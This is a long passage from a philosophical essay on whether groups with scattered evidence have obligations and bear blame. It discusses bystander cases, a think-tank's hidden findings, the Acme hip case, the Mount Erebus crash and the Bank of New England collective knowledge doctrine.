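The same change affects what Pacuit and colleagues conclude about the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. They rely on the account that at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and that about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. That account is disputed, but a case like it is possible. Every neighbour knew that the best histories included a call, but in some of those histories someone else made it. They conclude that no neighbour had even a default obligation to call, although the neighbours as a group were obligated to do something.

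This would refute the first part of the reductive thesis. The neighbours' evidence was also split in a small way, because each knew only that he or she hadn't called, and together these facts would have shown that nobody had.

But it is hard to believe that no neighbour ought to have called. An unnecessary call wastes a minute of the operator's time. Suppose this does 1 unit of harm, and staying silent when nobody else has called does 1,000. Then calling is better whenever the chance that nobody else has called is above about one in a thousand. One neighbour told her husband not to bother because there must have been thirty calls already, but she could hardly have been 99.9% sure that anyone had called. If each neighbour ought to have called, the case doesn't count against the thesis.

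In Pacuit and colleagues' remaining example, which they leave out of their formal treatment, a patient called Mary has a heart attack in hospital. Unlike Uma, the hospital can't use ignorance as an excuse, because it is obligated to know Mary's condition at all times. It has to set up procedures that keep the right people informed, and because it can't assume that all of its staff share the same values, it also needs rewards and punishments. This case is harder for the reductive thesis, because there may be no one in Ann's position who knew about the heart attack and kept quiet.

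### Members who have no reason to speak

Suppose a night porter hears a hospital fridge humming more loudly than usual. He has no idea what is in it. The pharmacist knows that it holds the hospital's whole stock of a vaccine, but she is at home and can't hear the hum. By morning the vaccine is ruined. The porter had no reason to think the noise worth mentioning, and the pharmacist had no reason to ask about it.

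Still, we might say that the hospital should have saved the vaccine. Fridges break down, and predictably, the people who hear one failing may not know what is inside. The hospital could have told porters to report such noises, or fitted an alarm. If so, the duty falls on whoever arranges these things. That person knew neither fact, and their mistake was not a failure to share information or to ask about this fridge. A defender of the thesis could call it a breach of a very broad duty of inquiry, but then "some member ought to have asked" means little more than "somebody ought to have organised things better".

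If the only sign of trouble had been a faint smell that anyone would have taken for floor polish, no sensible instruction would have covered it. The hospital would then have had no way to obtain the evidence, and so no obligation to act on it.

An unorganised group has nobody in charge to whom the duty could pass. Schwenkenbecher reports Virginia Held's suggestion that a random collection of people may be responsible for not forming a group that can make decisions. This is plausible for bystanders at an accident, but it doesn't help where nobody can tell that there is anything to decide.

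Members may also keep quiet because each expects, sometimes wrongly, that the others will. Schwenkenbecher describes research by the psychologists Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim on students who accepted that climate change was happening. Those who wrongly believed that their fellow students disagreed were less willing to discuss it, and showing concerned students what others really thought made them more willing. The reductive thesis can account for such cases, since somebody could have corrected the mistake by asking a question or stating an opinion.

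Members whose expectations are correct are harder to deal with. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, Collins discusses a case that Thomas Smith developed from one of Frank Jackson's. Everyone on a road is driving at 80. It would be safer if they all drove at 60, but anyone who slowed down alone would cause a lot of dangerous overtaking. Smith gives the drivers ten minutes to talk over an intercom, but stipulates that even if they all promised to slow down, none would believe that the others would do it, and that they all know this. He concludes that the drivers together have done wrong although no individual driver has.

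Collins replies by imagining that the drivers all work for a delivery company. In that case, the founders or managers ought to have made sure that the drivers could trust each other. If that was impossible or too much to ask, the company could not get everyone to drive at 60 and had no duty to do so. So in her version, either the people who run the company have a duty or there is none.

This reply is less convincing for the food inspectors who stay silent about their clues whatever the others do. Nothing stops them from speaking. If a firm habit of silence counted as an inability, any group could escape its obligations by being stubborn enough. The inspectors still seem obligated to withdraw the batch, even though none of them could have achieved anything by reporting alone.

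A defender of the thesis can still fault each inspector, because none of them would have reported a clue even if the others had. But the fault is in what each inspector *would* have done, not in failing to send a useful message, since there was no useful message to send. The defender therefore has to count readiness to join in as an individual duty, and we can't say what members should be ready to join in without mentioning what they ought to do together.

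### Channels that are full, broken or forbidden

When a message is likely to be more of a burden than a benefit, nobody has a duty to send it, and the group no longer has an obligation to act on the evidence it would have carried. This fits the thesis, but the burden on readers is harder to reconcile with it, because that burden depends on how many other people are writing.

Suppose 200 employees each send their manager one possibly relevant fact a day. She has time to read only 40 of the messages and picks them at random. Two of the facts reveal a danger only when combined. The chance that she reads both is 40/200 × 39/199, or about 4%.

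Now suppose the employees send only what seems fairly likely to matter, so that she receives 50 messages. Each of the two crucial facts has a 90% chance of being sent. The chance that she receives and reads both is 0.9 × 0.9 × 40/50 × 39/49, or about 52%. So the group is far less likely to notice the danger if everyone conscientiously shares everything that might be relevant than if they share only what seems fairly likely to matter.

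How selective an employee should be depends on how much the others send and how much the manager can read, so an employee can't work it out from the importance of his or her own fact. The company needs to choose a sensible threshold, and each employee's duty is to follow it. This reverses the order of explanation in the reductive thesis. We need to know how the company ought to arrange its messages before we can tell what its employees' duties to share are, so we can't use those duties to explain the company's obligation.

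Choosing the threshold is probably the manager's duty, but she has that duty because of her position. If she left, the company would still need to choose a threshold.

An example from recent work on group ignorance shows what can happen when a group's communication channel is bad. Yuri inspects brake pads for a manufacturer and discovers that a new line cracks in certain cold conditions, so it fails the industry's safety standards. He can tell the managers only through an ancient messaging system, which crashes several times before it sends his memo. Each crash sends the managers an error alert. They get so many of these alerts that they habitually ignore them, and they ignore Yuri's memo along with them. Everything else they know suggests that the brake pads are safe, so they put the pads on sale.

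In the case as described, Yuri did what he could by sharing what he had. If he had known that the managers weren't reading their messages, and had another way to reach them, he should have tried it, since the worry was about cracking brakes. The duty passes to the managers because they control the channel. They knew that the system barely worked, and they ought to have had it repaired or replaced.

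So some member did fail, though the failure began well before Yuri had anything to report. In another company, repairing the system might be nobody's job. A manager might reasonably assume that the technicians are dealing with it, while the technicians wait for a manager to approve the money. The company still ought to make sure that safety findings reach the people who approve its products, and this obligation stays with the company until it gives somebody the job.

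In other cases the channel works but the member isn't allowed to use it. Suppose two clinics each treat a patient for the same rare infection, and both patients work in the same restaurant kitchen. Neither clinic is allowed to tell the other about its patient. Together, their evidence suggests that the kitchen is dangerous, but neither clinic has broken a duty to share by protecting its patient's confidentiality. If the danger is grave enough, it may justify breaking confidentiality. Otherwise, a health authority allowed to receive reports from both clinics could notice the connection and close the kitchen. The duty then passes to that authority or, if none exists, to the people who should have created one. If there is no acceptable way to combine the reports, the evidence is out of reach and there is no obligation to act on it.

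In Dong's logic, a sender always shares everything the sender knows. Dong proves that if A may not share with C directly, then B may not share with C after hearing from A. An intermediary who forwards everything therefore can't make a forbidden disclosure acceptable. The health authority avoids this problem only because it can order the kitchen closed without naming the patients.

In Dong's own example, which reverses Outbreak, a company may sell a customer access to either of its two servers but not both. The first sale is permissible and makes the second impermissible, so no rule about a single server can capture the restriction. An employee who wants to sell access to one server must first find out whether a colleague has already sold access to the other. This duty to inquire limits what a member may share, and the employee has it because the company ought not to make both sales.

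### Does some member always fail?

Collins accepts only part of the reductive thesis. She argues that whenever a group agent fails to do its duty, some member has also failed, but that the group's duty is not identical to any collection of its members' duties. She is not writing about split evidence in particular, and the members' failures she has in mind go well beyond failures to share or ask.

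On her account, if a group ought to bring about some result, each member has two *membership duties*:

1. To use his or her role, as appropriate, to get the group to assign roles that would very probably bring about the result if enough members carried them out.
2. Once those roles exist, to use his or her own role, as appropriate, to help bring about the result.

These duties can go beyond a job description. If a university ought to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, a lecturer ought to use her position to push for this, even though her contract doesn't mention it. If a group has no roles suited to what it ought to do, it first has a duty to create them. Collins imagines that Médecins Sans Frontières ought to work in Syria but has no procedures for doing so. The equivalent in Yuri's company would be to give somebody responsibility for the messaging system.

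Collins's argument against identity begins with a complicated rescue that only a team of lifeguards can carry out. The rescue involves several tasks with precise timing, so the team must have divided them beforehand. If the same people were on the beach with no agreed division, each would lack the information to know what to do. The team can also arrange that if Sandra doesn't drag the boat to the water, Sandy will. Collins calls this structural control, because the team controls whether someone brings the boat without controlling who does. She argues that a duty to exercise this control belongs to the team.

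She also observes that a group's duty can stay the same as members come and go, while the list of individual duties changes every time. The brake-pad company's duty to get safety findings to the right people doesn't end when Yuri retires. The company would still have that duty if it abolished the posts responsible for it, and then perhaps nobody would have it as part of a job. This counts against the reply a reductionist might give, that it was only ever the duty of whoever holds those posts. It also seems a good reason to reject the second part of the reductive thesis, at least for organised groups.

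The other half of her position is less secure. Collins describes three ways in which members can fail:

- Some are negligent or malicious.
- Some set up the group badly, for instance without back-up roles or checks.
- Some have reasonable but false beliefs that their own contribution would be pointless, either because the others won't do their part or because the others will manage anyway.

Collins disagrees with Lawford-Smith about the last group. Lawford-Smith thinks such a belief releases a member from the duty, but Collins thinks it only excuses the member for not fulfilling it. She compares the member to someone who doesn't save a drowning toddler because they reasonably but falsely believe they would drown in the attempt. Nobody should blame that person, but it seems they haven't fully done what duty required.

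The choice between these views matters a great deal when evidence is split, because members then often have reasonable but incomplete beliefs. If their duties depend on all the facts, we can easily find a member who failed. On this view, the night porter ought to have reported the hum simply because doing so would have saved the vaccine. But we still wouldn't know how he should have acted given what he knew. If members' duties depend on their own evidence, the porter did nothing wrong, and we have to look for someone else who did.

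Collins also replies that if nobody could reasonably have done better, the group was unable to do what seemed to be required and so had no duty. She treats reasonable false beliefs at one point as blameless failures by members, and later as preventing the group's duty from arising. With both replies available, it is difficult to see what a counterexample could look like, though she says she has not proved that there are none.

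Perhaps whenever a group agent fails, some member has failed too. But that member might be the person who chose the messaging system twenty years ago, so it would not follow that someone who held part of the evidence ought to have shared it, or that someone who needed it ought to have asked.

### Duties that people hold together

Collins restricts her argument to group agents, so it leaves open whether a pair of people such as John and Eve can owe anything together. Schwenkenbecher suggests that they can. Some kinds of knowledge need more than one contributor. For example, the two friends won't both know that they both know where the concert is unless one sends the details and the other confirms. Joint deliberation also needs more than one contributor. If people ought to achieve something that none of them can achieve alone, it is natural to say that they have the obligation jointly.

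She argues only that if groups of some kind can have collective moral obligations, they can also have collective obligations to improve what they know. This gives someone who denies that unorganised groups can have collective moral obligations no new reason to accept that they can have obligations to improve what they know. She also agrees that members have individual duties to contribute, which vary with the circumstances, and that working together can be burdensome or risky. Sometimes people should act on what they already know rather than take time to combine it. Boyd Millar has defended a related shared responsibility to counter misinformation, which concerns what individuals come to believe more than what a group should do with scattered evidence.

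Fleisher and Šešelja (2022), in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, object that joint obligations fall on individuals, though only the group can meet them. Building on Frank Hindriks's work, they propose a duty with two stages. First, each individual ought to talk to the others about the harm, express willingness to prevent it and encourage them to help. The second stage begins only if enough people do this. They then form a *mobilised group*, which acquires an obligation to prevent the harm.

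Their main example is research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, scientists were investigating whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. Research on bacteria died out although nobody had disproved the bacterial hypothesis, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause. If earlier researchers could see that a promising idea was about to be dropped, each of them ought to have tried to get the others to save it. Since they didn't, the community never acquired an obligation to save it, and only the individuals are at fault.

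Applied to Outbreak, this view comes close to the reductive thesis. John and Eve never talked, so the pair never had an obligation to raise the alarm. Uncomfortably, their silence protects them from that obligation, though not from criticism as individuals. Another difficulty is that Fleisher and Šešelja require people who ought to mobilise others to be in a position to have a justified belief that the harm is coming. The ulcer researchers may have met this condition. John and Eve did not, so their duty to speak must come from the think-tank's norm and the possible value of their findings, rather than from a duty to mobilise against an outbreak.

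But the view departs from the thesis once people have talked. In one variation, the ulcer researchers all agree that the bacterial hypothesis must be saved and plan to fund new work on it, but they deliberate for so long about how to award the grants that research stops anyway. Fleisher and Šešelja hold that the researchers have failed as a group. Nobody withheld anything or neglected to ask. A reductionist would have to find a researcher who wasted the others' time, and there might not be one. Perhaps each of them raised a single sensible point about the grants, and there were too many points to discuss in time.

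## When a group's ignorance excuses it and when it does not

Whatever duties John and Eve broke, they can truthfully say that they didn't know an outbreak was coming. A case of one person's ignorance helps show whether that excuses them. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that the patient is allergic to it, and the patient dies. The doctor is to blame for the death if she didn't know because she misread the chart, but she has an excuse if a resident had failed to record the allergy.

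Giving the drug is an *unwitting act*, one that somebody does out of ignorance. Misreading the chart is what Holly Smith called a "benighting act", the earlier failure that left the doctor ignorant. De Haan connects the two acts with a pair of principles from the literature on individual blame:

- *Derivative Blameworthiness*: an agent is to blame for an unwitting act, or for its consequences, only if she is to blame for not knowing that the act was wrong.
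- *Reasonable Expectation*: an agent is to blame for not knowing a fact if and only if we could reasonably have expected her to take measures that would have avoided or remedied her ignorance.

Philosophers disagree about how much we can reasonably expect of people. Rosen and Zimmerman hold that ignorance is culpable only if it goes back to akrasia, when the person knew what they ought to do and did something else. On this view, a doctor who knows she should check the chart again but is too lazy to do it is to blame, but a doctor so overconfident that she never thinks of checking is not. William FitzPatrick thinks both can be to blame, because we can reasonably expect people not to give in to vices such as arrogance and laziness. John and Eve knew that they ought to share their findings, so they meet even Rosen and Zimmerman's stricter test. In the version where both are too lazy to do their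 reading, they may meet only FitzPatrick's test.

### Why each scientist's excuse fails for the pair

De Haan argues that John and Eve are to blame together for something that neither is to blame for individually. The argument has seven steps:

1. Nobody could predict the outbreak without both findings.
2. Eve kept her finding to herself, so John could not have predicted the outbreak. John's silence put Eve in the same position.
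3. It is therefore unfair to expect either of them, individually, to have known that an outbreak was coming. By Reasonable Expectation, neither is individually to blame for not knowing.
4. Together, however, they had both findings, several chances to share them and a trustworthy promise of confidentiality, and the inference was not too difficult. It is fair to expect the two of them to have known.
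5. So they are together to blame for not knowing, although neither is individually to blame for it.
6. By Derivative Blameworthiness, neither is individually to blame for failing to prevent the outbreak.
7. The pair's ignorance is no excuse for the pair, and anyone in their role could foresee that keeping quiet might be disastrous. So the pair is to blame for failing to prevent the outbreak.

Derivative Blameworthiness states only a necessary condition for blame, so it cannot establish step 7 by itself. De Haan adds that people who are to blame for their ignorance are *typically* to blame, to some degree, for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of acting on it. Step 4 is more contentious because it applies a principle about agents to a pair that de Haan agrees is not an agent. He can reply that expecting something of the pair just means expecting it of two people who each have a part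 to play.

It is also doubtful that John could not have avoided his ignorance. If he had presented his finding, Eve would have had both findings and would probably have seen that an outbreak was coming. Someone who hides a result for fear of theft would be unlikely to hide an imminent epidemic. So John could have ended his own ignorance by speaking, which he already had a duty to do. De Haan points out that Eve might not have drawn the conclusion. But if the inference is easy enough to expect of the two of them, Eve would probably have drawn it, so John's excuse looks weak.

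Adding a third scientist repairs the argument. De Haan mentions a version with three scientists, in which predicting the outbreak takes three findings, though he uses it to answer a different objection, that the inference is so trivial that giving Eve the missing finding would amount to telling her about the outbreak. In this version, if only John had spoken, each of his colleagues would still have lacked one finding, and all three would have stayed ignorant. Each scientist can truthfully say that speaking up alone would have left everyone ignorant, but the three of them together can't use this as an excuse. The lazy version works the same way with only two people, because even if John had read and presented his studies, Eve would still not have read hers.

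### Whether anything is left to blame

The simplest reply to de Haan is that John and Eve are each to blame, perhaps seriously, for keeping quiet, but nobody is to blame for the ignorance that followed. De Haan answers that this accounts for how much they are to blame, but not for everything they are to blame for. Even if we blame John severely for his silence, we are still not blaming anyone for the epidemic.

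A critic may ask why anyone has to be to blame for the epidemic. Suppose a scientist at another think-tank hides a similar finding for the same selfish reason, but his colleagues have found nothing related to it and nobody comes to harm. He behaved just as badly as John. If blame depends only on how people behave and why, the deaths do not add to anyone's blame. By the same reasoning, the doctor who misread the chart would be equally to blame if the patient had turned out to have no allergies. This is a respectable view about moral luck, but it concerns blame in general, so anyone who does blame the doctor for the death needs a different argument against de Haan.

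A better objection is that Derivative Blameworthiness applies to unwitting acts, and John's silence was not unwitting, because he knew that he ought to share his finding. His ignorance might excuse his failure to raise the alarm, but the deaths were also a consequence of his silence, and de Haan says that disastrous consequences were reasonably foreseeable. So perhaps John and Eve are each individually to blame for the deaths after all. De Haan replies that John could not reasonably have avoided his inaction, even if he is to blame for not sharing, but this reply addresses his failure to raise the alarm and not his silence.

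This critic seems to be right about the original case. The version with three scientists is harder to explain this way, because no one person's silence made any difference. The critic would have to say that John is to blame for deaths that would have occurred even if he had done everything he should. Some philosophers accept such claims about harms that several people cause together, but blaming each individual is then no longer obviously simpler than blaming the three as a group.

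Alternatively, perhaps John is to blame for Eve's ignorance and Eve for John's. De Haan models this suggestion on a case from Sanford Goldberg. A rookie baseball player loses a game because he doesn't know that a ball is still in play after it hits third base. He should have known, but it is his coach's fault that he didn't. De Haan finds three differences between the coach and the scientists. The coach knows the rule, whereas neither scientist knew about the outbreak. If the coach didn't know the rule, he would be to blame for that too. And the coach could have ended the player's ignorance just by telling him the rule, whereas John could only have given Eve something she needed to work out the rest.

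De Haan objects to the view that people are to blame for someone's ignorance whenever they culpably withhold something *necessary* for ending it. In De Haan's counterexample, a secretary forgets to book a laboratory for a scientist on the brink of finding a cure, and no laboratory is free at any time in the next semester. It would be strange to blame the secretary for the scientist's ignorance of the cure. The view also fails if somebody else knew John's finding, because John's help would then not have been necessary. To still blame him, we would have to blame people for withholding anything that might have contributed, and almost everyone would be to blame for somebody's ignorance.

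This shows that the principle is too broad, but a defender could limit it to people whose role is to inform others. John's job included telling colleagues about threats from disease X so that they could notice dangers he couldn't see. The secretary's job had no such connection with medical discoveries, so under the narrower principle John would be to blame and the secretary would not. The defender could also apply this principle to the version with three scientists by holding each partly to blame for what the others didn't know, but would then need to explain why a contribution that would have changed nothing is enough for blame.

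John and Eve can each feel guilty about what the two of them did, as well as about their own silence, so blaming the pair does not leave nobody to feel the guilt. Some philosophers argue that only conscious beings can be accountable to others, and that organisations such as companies and think-tanks are not conscious. If they are right, blaming an unorganised pair is easier to justify than blaming the organisation it belongs to.

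### Why the think-tank may be blameless

Even if organisations can be to blame, de Haan doubts that this think-tank is, which he imagines as having ten members. If it had appointed someone to issue a warning and that person had done nothing, the others could have noticed and appointed somebody else, so the think-tank might share the blame. But when a member keeps back a finding that nobody else knows about, the others can't tell that anything is missing. The think-tank had the right norms and did not make sharing difficult. In de Haan's view, it did everything it could, and two members did their jobs badly.

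This is less convincing than his argument about the pair. The think-tank could have asked every member for unpublished results at each meeting, or assigned one person to read everybody's notes. Whether it ought to have done so depends on how burdensome these precautions would have been and how much harm they might have prevented. The norms had never failed, which is a reason to trust them. But an organisation that protects the world from deadly diseases arguably shouldn't depend on voluntary reports from people who compete to publish first.

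### Evidence, procedure and stakes

Nathan Biebel's account of culpable ignorance gives the stakes a central place. His *Justification Thesis* connects excuses with epistemic justification, which concerns whether an agent may hold a certain belief. The version for group agents is the *Group Justification Thesis*:

- A group agent has an excuse because of its ignorance only if that ignorance is justified.
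- A group agent is culpable despite its ignorance only if that ignorance is not justified.

If every group that does wrong out of ignorance either has an excuse or is culpable, then justified ignorance always excuses and unjustified ignorance never does. Three factors determine whether ignorance is justified:

- *Evidence*: what the agent believes must fit the evidence it has.
- *Procedure*: the agent must have taken reasonable steps to improve that evidence, such as checking records or running tests.
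- *Stakes*: the worse a mistake would be, and the more likely it is, the more evidence and effort the agent needs.

A doctor who glances at a chart because he is late for golf, and misses a penicillin allergy, still believes what his evidence supports, since he never saw the entry. His failure is procedural, because he didn't take reasonable care in reading the chart. But the ease of a check doesn't settle whether someone has to make it. A guest who makes herself a cup of black tea could easily ask whether her host is saving it for his mother's birthday, but nobody thinks she has to, because much less depends on the tea than on the chart. Remote possibilities also count for little, so parents can give a child peanut butter without first testing for a new allergy.

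Two agents with the same evidence can differ in whether that evidence is good enough to rely on. Suppose a company's tests make it 95% likely that a product is safe. If relying on that conclusion would do four times as much harm when it is false as it does good when it is true, relying on it is worthwhile above 80% confidence, so the evidence is good enough. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99% and the same evidence falls short. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that such differences affect whether a *belief* is justified, and not only whether it is safe to act on.

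Biebel uses this view to separate a group from its members. In one example, Calvin manages the development of an artificial hip for a company called Acme. Its scientists have tested the hip rigorously and tell him that it is very probably safe. Company policy also requires tests by independent laboratories, but waiting for them could cost Acme hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and Calvin his bonus. He has been with Acme for 25 years, and the board trusts him to make exceptions. He puts the hip on sale. The independent results then show a high risk of severe and possibly deadly infection.

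On this account, Calvin's personal belief that the hip was safe was justified, because he could do little harm by acting on it outside his job, but Acme's belief was not, because Acme was going to sell the hip to hospitals. Acme was therefore culpably ignorant, although nobody in the company was culpable for being ignorant *of the same fact*.

Some of Acme's members are to blame along with the company. Calvin knew he was breaking the policy, and the board knew it was letting him. On Biebel's account, most of the blame belongs to the board, whose permission reduces Calvin's share. The members' knowing breaches of procedure explain the company's culpable ignorance. Outbreak is similar, since John and Eve also knew they were breaking a rule meant to keep their colleagues informed.

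The weak point is the verdict on Calvin. It seems artificial to ask what he could do with his belief outside his job, when his only likely use for it was deciding whether to sell the hip. Many epistemologists also reject pragmatic encroachment. They could say that Calvin and Acme were both justified in believing that the hip was safe, but that Acme was reckless to act on this belief when so much depended on it. Acme would still be to blame, but for taking a risk rather than for its ignorance.

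When evidence is scattered, procedure matters more than the other two factors. A company like Yuri's, whose managers ignore a failing message system, can believe exactly what its evidence supports and still have no excuse. The same test is less favourable to the think-tank than de Haan's verdict is. Nothing in the think-tank's evidence suggested an outbreak, but with so many lives at risk, a norm of sharing that nobody checked might not have been enough.

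### When it is the group that does not know

Governments and companies use ignorance as an excuse. Brown's (2022) *Group excuse from blameless ignorance* gives the example of a government that defends its response to coronavirus by saying that it didn't know how infectious a new variant was. Brown assumes that such groups are morally responsible agents and argues that, if so, ignorance can excuse them just as it excuses individuals.

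In *Groups as epistemic and moral agents*, Brown explains a group's blameless ignorance non-summatively, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient that some, most or all of the group's members are blamelessly ignorant. Suppose an analyst in a health ministry works out how infectious the variant is and reports it at once, but the cabinet has to decide before even a well-run ministry could pass the result on. The government may have a good excuse even though one member knows. Now suppose instead that no minister has heard the result because the government abolished the office that used to brief them. Ministers who took up their posts afterwards may be blameless, but the government doesn't seem to be.

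The pooled account of group evidence makes the first government's excuse hard to understand. On that account, the government had the decisive evidence as soon as the analyst did, so its excuse would have to be that it was slow to use evidence it already had. It seems more accurate to say that the evidence had not yet reached the government.

A group can also make itself unable to receive evidence. *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (De Haan 2022) discusses the more extreme case in which a group loses its ability to respond to moral reasons at all. A group needs access to evidence held by members at every level, including junior employees who can pass a worry up the chain of command. A group that can't obtain the evidence on one occasion may have an excuse, but one that has reorganised itself so that it can no longer take up moral considerations is exempt, because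 it is no longer a moral agent, and this looks like an easy way for a company to escape blame.

De Haan traces the later wrong back to the decision to reorganise. The company is exempt while it lacks moral competence, but once it recovers, it becomes answerable for what it did. A company can always recover, at least in principle, because its members or outsiders can change its structure again. The same reasoning applies more simply to a company that keeps its moral competence but stops laboratory results from reaching its managers. Arranging not to know is a benighting act, so the resulting ignorance does not excuse the company.

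### Blame for a group and for none of its members

David Copp argues that a group can be to blame for something when none of its members is. This claim, his collective moral autonomy thesis, is stronger than Biebel's account needs. As de Haan reports the argument, everyone involved in a company's wrongful act might have a legitimate excuse, while the company has none of these excuses. If we may blame only individuals, then nobody can be blamed for the wrong, which Philip Pettit compares to a deficit in the accounts.

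Philosophers have discussed the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed everyone on board. The airline had changed the route in the autopilot, and nobody told the pilot. Who was at fault is disputed, but according to the account they rely on, pilots usually heard of such changes informally, shortly before take-off. No employee had the job of telling them, and other airlines had the same practice, so the people who designed the system had an excuse too. The evidence was split between the ground staff, who knew the new route, and the pilot, who was flying it. If this account is right, the airline may be to blame although no individual is.

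Kirk Ludwig, who rejects Copp's argument, tests such claims by imagining a group with only one member. In a one-person airline, the pilot would have changed the route herself, so she could hardly say that nobody had told her. If she had some other good excuse, such as a sudden illness that affected her memory, it would be odd to excuse her but still blame the airline. So it seems that a group's blame is never really separate from its members' blame, and that a larger group only makes it harder to see who is to blame.

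This test is less decisive when evidence is split. Shrinking the airline to one person gives that person all the evidence, which removes the division that excused the employees. The test therefore shows only that one person can't have that kind of excuse against herself, not that several people can't each have one. De Haan makes a broader complaint in an abstract published by the University of Vienna, which is that both sides in the debate take individuals as the standard that groups must meet. If responsible groups need not resemble responsible people in every respect, what happens to a group of one matters less.

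Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, defends Copp's thesis as a modest claim that is compatible with explaining groups through individuals and with our ordinary views about individual responsibility. Copp replied to two critics, Ludwig and Seumas Miller, in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012).

De Haan's claim about Outbreak does not depend on the outcome of the debate over Copp's thesis. That thesis is about organised groups, and its difficult cases are those in which every member behaved acceptably. John and Eve are not an organised group, and both behaved badly. De Haan needs to claim only that neither person's own wrongdoing makes them individually to blame for everything that followed.

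### Obligation and blame can come apart

On de Haan's account, different verdicts apply to the individuals, the pair and the think-tank:

| Who | Obligation to prevent the outbreak? | To blame for the outbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| John or Eve individually | no, only to share | no, only for not sharing |
| John and Eve together | de Haan leaves this open | yes |
| The think-tank | yes, if it is a moral agent | no |

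The think-tank had an obligation but is not to blame for failing to meet it. This makes sense if a group's obligations depend on its reachable evidence, while blame depends on whether the group is at fault for not bringing that evidence together. Both findings were reachable, so the think-tank ought to have raised the alarm. If it had also organised itself as well as anyone could ask, it has an excuse for not doing so. On the uptake standard, by contrast, it had no obligation to raise the alarm because neither finding had come up at a meeting, so it needs no excuse.

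Blame without a group-level obligation is harder to accept, because people are normally to blame only when they have failed to do something they ought to have done. De Haan agrees that if John and Eve are to blame for not knowing, somebody must have broken an obligation to find things out or pass them on. But the broken obligations can be individual ones, one for each scientist.

Suppose two farmhands must each fasten one latch on a gate, which stays shut only if both latches are fastened. Both forget, and the cattle get out. Each can say that the gate would have swung open even if they had fastened their own latch, but the two of them together cannot say that the loss was unavoidable. It is natural to blame them both for it, even if their employer told each of them only to fasten one latch and never mentioned keeping the gate shut. As long as everything goes to plan, a further duty on the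 pair to keep the gate shut would not require either of them to do more. That duty would matter if a latch broke, since somebody would then have to tie the gate shut.

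## How courts add up what employees know

Many criminal statutes punish a company only for what it did knowingly or wilfully, so courts have to decide what a company knew. Courts in the United States usually apply *respondeat superior*, which attributes to a company the acts and mental states of any employee who was doing the company's work and acting at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors must then show that one employee had the whole guilty state of mind, and it is not enough that two employees each knew half of the relevant facts.

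Some courts go further and hold that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. The best-known source of this *collective knowledge doctrine* is a case about cash withdrawals in Boston.

### The bank and its cash customer

James McDonough was a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Time's *My, What a Friendly Customer* put the withdrawals in the indictment at $817,200. According to the authorities, McDonough had also given a head teller envelopes of cash and brought the staff a lot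 of wine at Christmas.

The bank was guilty only if it had *wilfully* failed to report, meaning that it knew about the duty and intended to disobey it. The bank argued that the rules did not clearly apply to a customer who used several small cheques. Writing for the federal appeals court in Boston, Bownes (1987) rejected this argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, because the rules counted physical transfers of cash and McDonough had received one transfer each time. The harder question was whether the bank knew that it had to report these transfers.

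The trial judge had given the jury two ways to find that the bank knew about the reporting requirement. The bank knew about it if any employee had learned on the job that such withdrawals were reportable. The jury could also add up what different employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. If those parts together amounted to knowledge that the requirement existed, the bank knew that too.

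The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. It argued that if one part of a company has half of a piece of information and another part has the other half, the company does not have the whole piece. John and Eve's think-tank could make the same argument about the two findings in Outbreak.

Bownes upheld the instruction. He reasoned that large companies divide their work into small components, and that what a company knows about an operation is the total of what the people running those components know, whether or not they know what the others are doing. He quoted an earlier decision about a trucking company, which held that a corporation "cannot plead innocence" by arguing that no single employee had all the information and understood its significance. He called the instruction necessary as well as proper, because the bank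 was compartmentalised like any large company.

On the pooled account of group evidence, the bank has the three facets as evidence. The instruction goes further, because under it the bank is also deemed to know the conclusion that follows from them, even if nobody has drawn it. The bank is therefore deemed to know whatever its employees have as distributed knowledge. The legal doctrine is narrower than the pooled account in one respect, since it covers only what employees learn within the scope of their jobs. It excludes the lecturer's secret contract with another university, which Brown used as an objection to pooling, but includes John's and Eve's findings.

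The prosecution hardly needed to combine what different employees knew, because the branch's two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, both knew how McDonough withdrew his money and knew about the reporting duty. A memo had required all head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions that came to more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both women. A former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately left one unreported because McDonough was "a good customer".

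The jury nevertheless acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank break the law. It also acquitted McDonough, and convicted only the bank. The bank appears to have been a guilty group with innocent members, but the verdict doesn't settle this because juries don't give reasons. The jurors may have thought that the bank's knowledge was divided among its employees, or that someone who was not on trial had known everything. The case therefore establishes what a judge may tell a jury about scattered knowledge, but not that the bank's knowledge was scattered.

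### Knowledge and intent

Even if the bank knew about its duty, it might have failed to report by accident, so the jury also had to decide whether the failure was wilful. The trial judge did not tell the jurors to add up the employees' intentions. They had to find either that some employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. To judge indifference, they were to consider whether the bank told its employees about the law, checked that they followed it, responded to warnings and carried out its own policies.

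Adding up knowledge means treating facts that several people know separately as if one person knew them all. Inferring indifference is more like how we ordinarily work out what a person cares about. A missing training course, an unread warning and an unenforced policy might each have an innocent explanation, but together they can show that an organisation did not care whether it obeyed the law, even if no employee shared any of that indifference.

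Bownes accepted this part of the instruction too. Employees had found the withdrawals odd, and some suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker arranging them to avoid the reporting rules. The jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. So the bank could be at fault because it had plenty of reason to inquire and breached its duty to do so.

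Under the instruction, the think-tank knew that an outbreak was coming, since John and Eve made their findings on the job. But it had a norm of sharing that nobody had broken before, so it would be hard to call the think-tank flagrantly indifferent.

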